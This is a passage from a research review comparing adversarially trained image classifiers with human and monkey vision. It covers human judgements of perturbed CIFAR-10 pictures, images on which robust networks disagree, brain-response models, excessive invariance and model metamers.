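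The agreement between the two limits near 90% is less impressive than it seems. One comes from a long extrapolation over many networks, and the other from three insiders looking at pictures altered to fool a single network. A different network would yield different perturbations and spoil different pictures. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, so a change of eight steps per value can hide much of the little detail they have.

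There is stronger evidence that the network sometimes errs as people do. On roughly 280 test pictures, the perturbation that misled the network also led most of the people to the same wrong answer. The other 1,902 pictures remained readable to people, but the network still got them wrong.

### Signs that robust networks move towards people

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns. An attacker then has to change stronger patterns, so the perturbation often has visible structure. Gaziv and colleagues relied on this effect to make perturbations that changed most people's answers.

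In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from pure static and followed the gradient for one CIFAR-10 class until the network gave that class a probability above 90%. The result still looked like static with an ordinary network, and for every class with a network that had 43% accuracy under attack. A network with 60% accuracy under attack produced a recognisable dog and horse, and one with 71% produced a horse, a dog and a deer. Robust training can therefore produce object-like gradients, but most classes still looked like noise even in the best of these networks.

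McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, looked for a similar effect in models of the human brain. Each model was a weighted sum of the values in one layer of a network, fitted to brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 pictures. The scans covered areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. Models built on ordinary networks predicted the responses about as well as those built on adversarially trained networks.

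A perturbation of ℓ2 size 5, which pilot tests suggested people could not see, drastically changed the brain responses predicted by models built on ordinary networks. Shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect. Fitting a network to brain data therefore does not remove its fragility, because the predictions come from a weighted sum that still depends on the network's fragile features. Models built on robust networks were much more stable.

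McNeal and Ratan Murty then enlarged each perturbation until it had a fixed effect on the predicted response. For the robust networks, perturbations aimed at the face area made a picture more or less face-like, and those meant to excite the scene area turned people into background. For ordinary networks, a much smaller perturbation had the same effect on the predicted response, and it showed nothing recognisable.

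Perturbations from the robust networks also transferred better to other models, especially to other robust ones. But the robust networks all shared one design and differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, which weakens this evidence. Nobody has yet shown these altered pictures to people in a scanner, so their effects on the brain are still only predictions. Guo and colleagues' recordings from a monkey are consistent with those predictions, since single sites were about as sensitive as units in robust networks.

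### Images on which robust networks disagree

Ordinary photographs are a poor test of whether two observers draw the line between categories in the same place. A robust network and a person will both call a clear photograph of a lion a lion, even if they draw that line in different places. An image that one network confidently calls a lion and another confidently calls a race car is more informative, because at least one of the networks must disagree with a person's answer.

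Reznik and colleagues built 1,008 such images from four adversarially trained ImageNet networks: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. For each pair of networks, they chose two of eight classes, A and B, and searched for an image x that minimised

−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. The sum is small only if the first network is confident of A and the second of B.

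Reznik and colleagues searched for images by adjusting the 130 numbers that controlled BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of objects, rather than by altering pixels directly. Earlier attempts to alter pixels using pairs of robust networks had often produced images that people couldn't recognise, and a network's classification of a meaningless image is weak evidence about its category boundaries. The search used trial and error instead of gradients, so a hidden gradient could not have affected it.

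Sixty people each judged 168 of the images without a time limit. They chose between the two classes and said how certain they were. Each network was scored on the images designed so that it and another network would classify them differently.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other people who saw the image | 85.0–86.8% |

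The four scores have to average about 50% whatever the networks are like, because every answer a person gives matches exactly one of the two networks being compared. Individual networks could still have scored well above the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's probabilities, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%, and the others' scores fell. In the real data, people agreed with each network about equally often, so none of the four has boundaries clearly closer to people's.

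The four networks remained near 50% even on images that all ten viewers classified the same way, and on answers that people marked as certain, so the result can't be explained by images that nobody can classify. For answers marked as certain, the majority of other viewers was right about 93% of the time. A score that took confidence into account, running from −1 to 1, showed a weak match with people for the two convolutional networks (0.10 and 0.15), but no statistically reliable match for the two transformers.

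Comparing a network that has been attacked with people who haven't is somewhat unfair. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that a person might also have individual weaknesses, if anyone could search for them. They therefore tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, and the best reached 73.2%, while pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time. Pairs of these networks agreed only 67.2% of the time, so the networks had no shared alternative to human judgement either.

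This comparison is fairer, and the gap of 14 points is much smaller than the first table suggests. The gap may still overstate the difference on everyday pictures, because the test images exploit weaknesses of closely related networks. Among the 17 networks, those that were more accurate under attack did not agree more with people, though a sample this small could miss a moderate correlation.

The experiment included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training had brought the tested networks closer to people. Earlier work by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) suggests that it does. When a robust network and an ordinary one classified an image of a digit or CIFAR-10 class differently, people tended to agree with the robust one. Both results can hold if robust training brings a network closer to people but still leaves it well short of human agreement.

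### The comparison with monkeys

Recordings from monkeys show less evidence of even that partial movement. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares networks with neurons in two visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. Two monkeys viewed 3,200 pictures of objects from eight categories, and the data included 100 neurons from each.

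The method takes two categories, say cars and boats, and finds the weighted sum of an observer's responses that best separates them. This sum gives each picture a value for how car-like or boat-like it is to that observer. If two observers find the same cars typical and the same cars boat-like, their values correlate, even if one observer is more accurate than the other. The calculation also corrects for noise in the recordings.

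| Pair of observers | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary ImageNet networks and the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks and the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training did not make the networks more similar to the monkeys. The drop from 0.29 to 0.27 is well within the spread between networks. But it made the networks much more similar to each other, even when their designs differed. They seem to reach a shared solution that differs from the monkeys'. The figure of 0.57 for similarity between monkeys is rough because it comes from only two animals, but the networks fall so far below it that the conclusion probably doesn't depend on its exact value.

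These results do not contradict those of McNeal and Ratan Murty. They tested which direction of change to a single picture most easily alters a predicted response, whereas the monkey comparison ranks whole pictures against each other, so a network could improve on the first test without improving on the second. Similarly, Hoak, Li and McDaniel found that average similarity to human vision correlated only weakly overall with accuracy under attack across 144 models and 105 benchmarks.

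### Changes that people notice and networks ignore

An adversarial perturbation changes the network's answer but not the person's. Accuracy under attack doesn't measure the reverse error, in which a change to the image can alter the person's answer but not the network's. For example, if a classifier recognised cats only by their fur, someone could replace a cat's outline with a dog's while keeping the fur, and the classifier's scores would stay the same.

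Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) defined this failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. It occurs when a person assigns two inputs, x and x*, to different classes but the network gives identical outputs for both, however much or little the inputs differ.

To produce such pairs, they built a network that can run backwards. It turns a picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture has pixel values, uses the first 1,000 as class scores and ignores the rest. Because this loses no information, any complete list can be turned back into a picture. They combined the scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

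This network classified ImageNet images about as well as VGG19, with an error rate of 29.5% against 28.7%. A gradient-based search found similar pairs for an ordinary ResNet-152, although its scores matched only approximately.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual error function. Once the scores contain enough evidence to identify the label on the training data, using the rest of the evidence does little to reduce the error. In one test in 100 dimensions, a network learned to tell points on a small sphere from points on a sphere ten times as large, and made no errors. The team could still move a point from the small sphere to the large one without changing the network's prediction.

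Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured the extent of this with human observers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but looks the same to an observer. A model metamer is the equivalent for a network. They started with white noise and adjusted it until it produced the same values in a chosen layer as a natural photograph. All later layers then match too, including the final answer.

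People only had to put each metamer in the right one of 16 categories, not find it identical to the photograph. They usually succeeded with metamers from early layers, but did little better than guessing with those from the last layers of ten ordinary vision networks, many of which looked like noise. Changes to training or design made metamers easier to recognise in some cases, but late-layer metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural photographs in every network tested.

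Other networks also had trouble recognising these metamers, and how well they did was a good predictor of how well people did. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, not required by the task. A network's robustness to attack also didn't fully predict how recognisable its metamers were, which suggests that the two failures need separate tests.

Robust training can worsen the reverse failure, in which a network keeps its answer when the true class changes. For example, a classifier might have a single input value, with true class A below 0.5 and B above it. With ε = 0.3, a class B training example at 0.6 requires the answer B everywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, so training teaches the network to give the wrong answer between 0.3 and 0.5. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that real classifiers trained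 to withstand small perturbations were more vulnerable to this failure than undefended ones. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid pictures raise the same concern. Their early results suggest that such pictures also arise during training, where the network has to learn the original label for a picture that no longer shows the object.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) looked for very large changes to a picture that don't change a network's answer. The attack lowers the error for the correct label while moving the picture at least a set distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept the right answer with almost full confidence at an ℓ2 size of 16, an average change of 0.29 per value. Five people were right 85% of the time on clean pictures and about 8% of the time on pictures changed by that amount. The 8% figure comes from only 12 judgements, but most of them were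 "cannot tell".

This result is partly unsurprising, because random noise of the same size made the pictures just as unreadable to people, and the attack chose changes that the network would tolerate. The attack's success against an adversarially trained network is more telling. That network had 45% accuracy under ordinary attack, but its resistance to small harmful changes gave it no protection against this attack, which succeeded every time. A second network recognised only 48.5% of the pictures, so some of the evidence left in them was specific to the attacked network.

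### Why stability near each picture settles so little

Adversarial training controls a network's answers only near the training pictures. Suppose class A has a training example at 0 on a line, class B has one at 10, and answers must stay the same within a distance of 1 from each example. The boundary between the classes can then lie anywhere from 1 to 9. If people place it at 3 and a network places it at 7, both meet this requirement, but they disagree about everything between 3 and 7.

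Real pictures leave far more room for such disagreement. With a limit of 4/255, a perturbation of a 224 by 224 photograph can have an ℓ2 size of at most 6.1, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Reznik and colleagues' images could lie anywhere in that gap. The training had never specified an answer for images there, so their networks could disagree with people's answers without failing at what they were trained to do.

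Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much a network accepts as a member of one class. They collected the inputs that had started as static and ended with a probability above 90%, and computed the number of directions in which these inputs vary:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the variance along one of n perpendicular directions. If the inputs vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the others, d is 10. For natural CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, d was about 10. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network's inputs, and about 250 for those of the most robust networks. Across 18 networks, those that were more accurate under attack tended to have lower values of d.

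Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become fully robust until they accept as narrow a range of inputs as people do, but the measurement doesn't quite support that. If a network classifies static as a cat after only a slight change, the collected inputs are still mostly static, which varies in every direction. A high d may therefore mean little more than that the starting point was already close to the "cat" region. The comparison with people is also indirect, because it uses natural photographs rather than everything a person would accept as a cat. Still, for most classes, even the most robust networks confidently accept inputs in which people see only noise.

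A different training objective might constrain the network's behavior on images farther from the training pictures. Jacobsen and colleagues added a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers the main classifier ignores, and trained the network to make this second classifier fail. If the ignored numbers don't predict the class, all the evidence for it must be in the scores. They proved that this still holds under certain changes to the data, provided the changes don't make the ignored numbers informative again.

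Reznik and colleagues suggest using generative classifiers, which learn what the pictures in each class look like, not only how to tell the classes apart. Golan and colleagues found that such classifiers predicted people's answers on digits and CIFAR-10 classes better than conventional ones did. No one has tested whether they would draw more human-like boundaries among the thousand classes of ImageNet.
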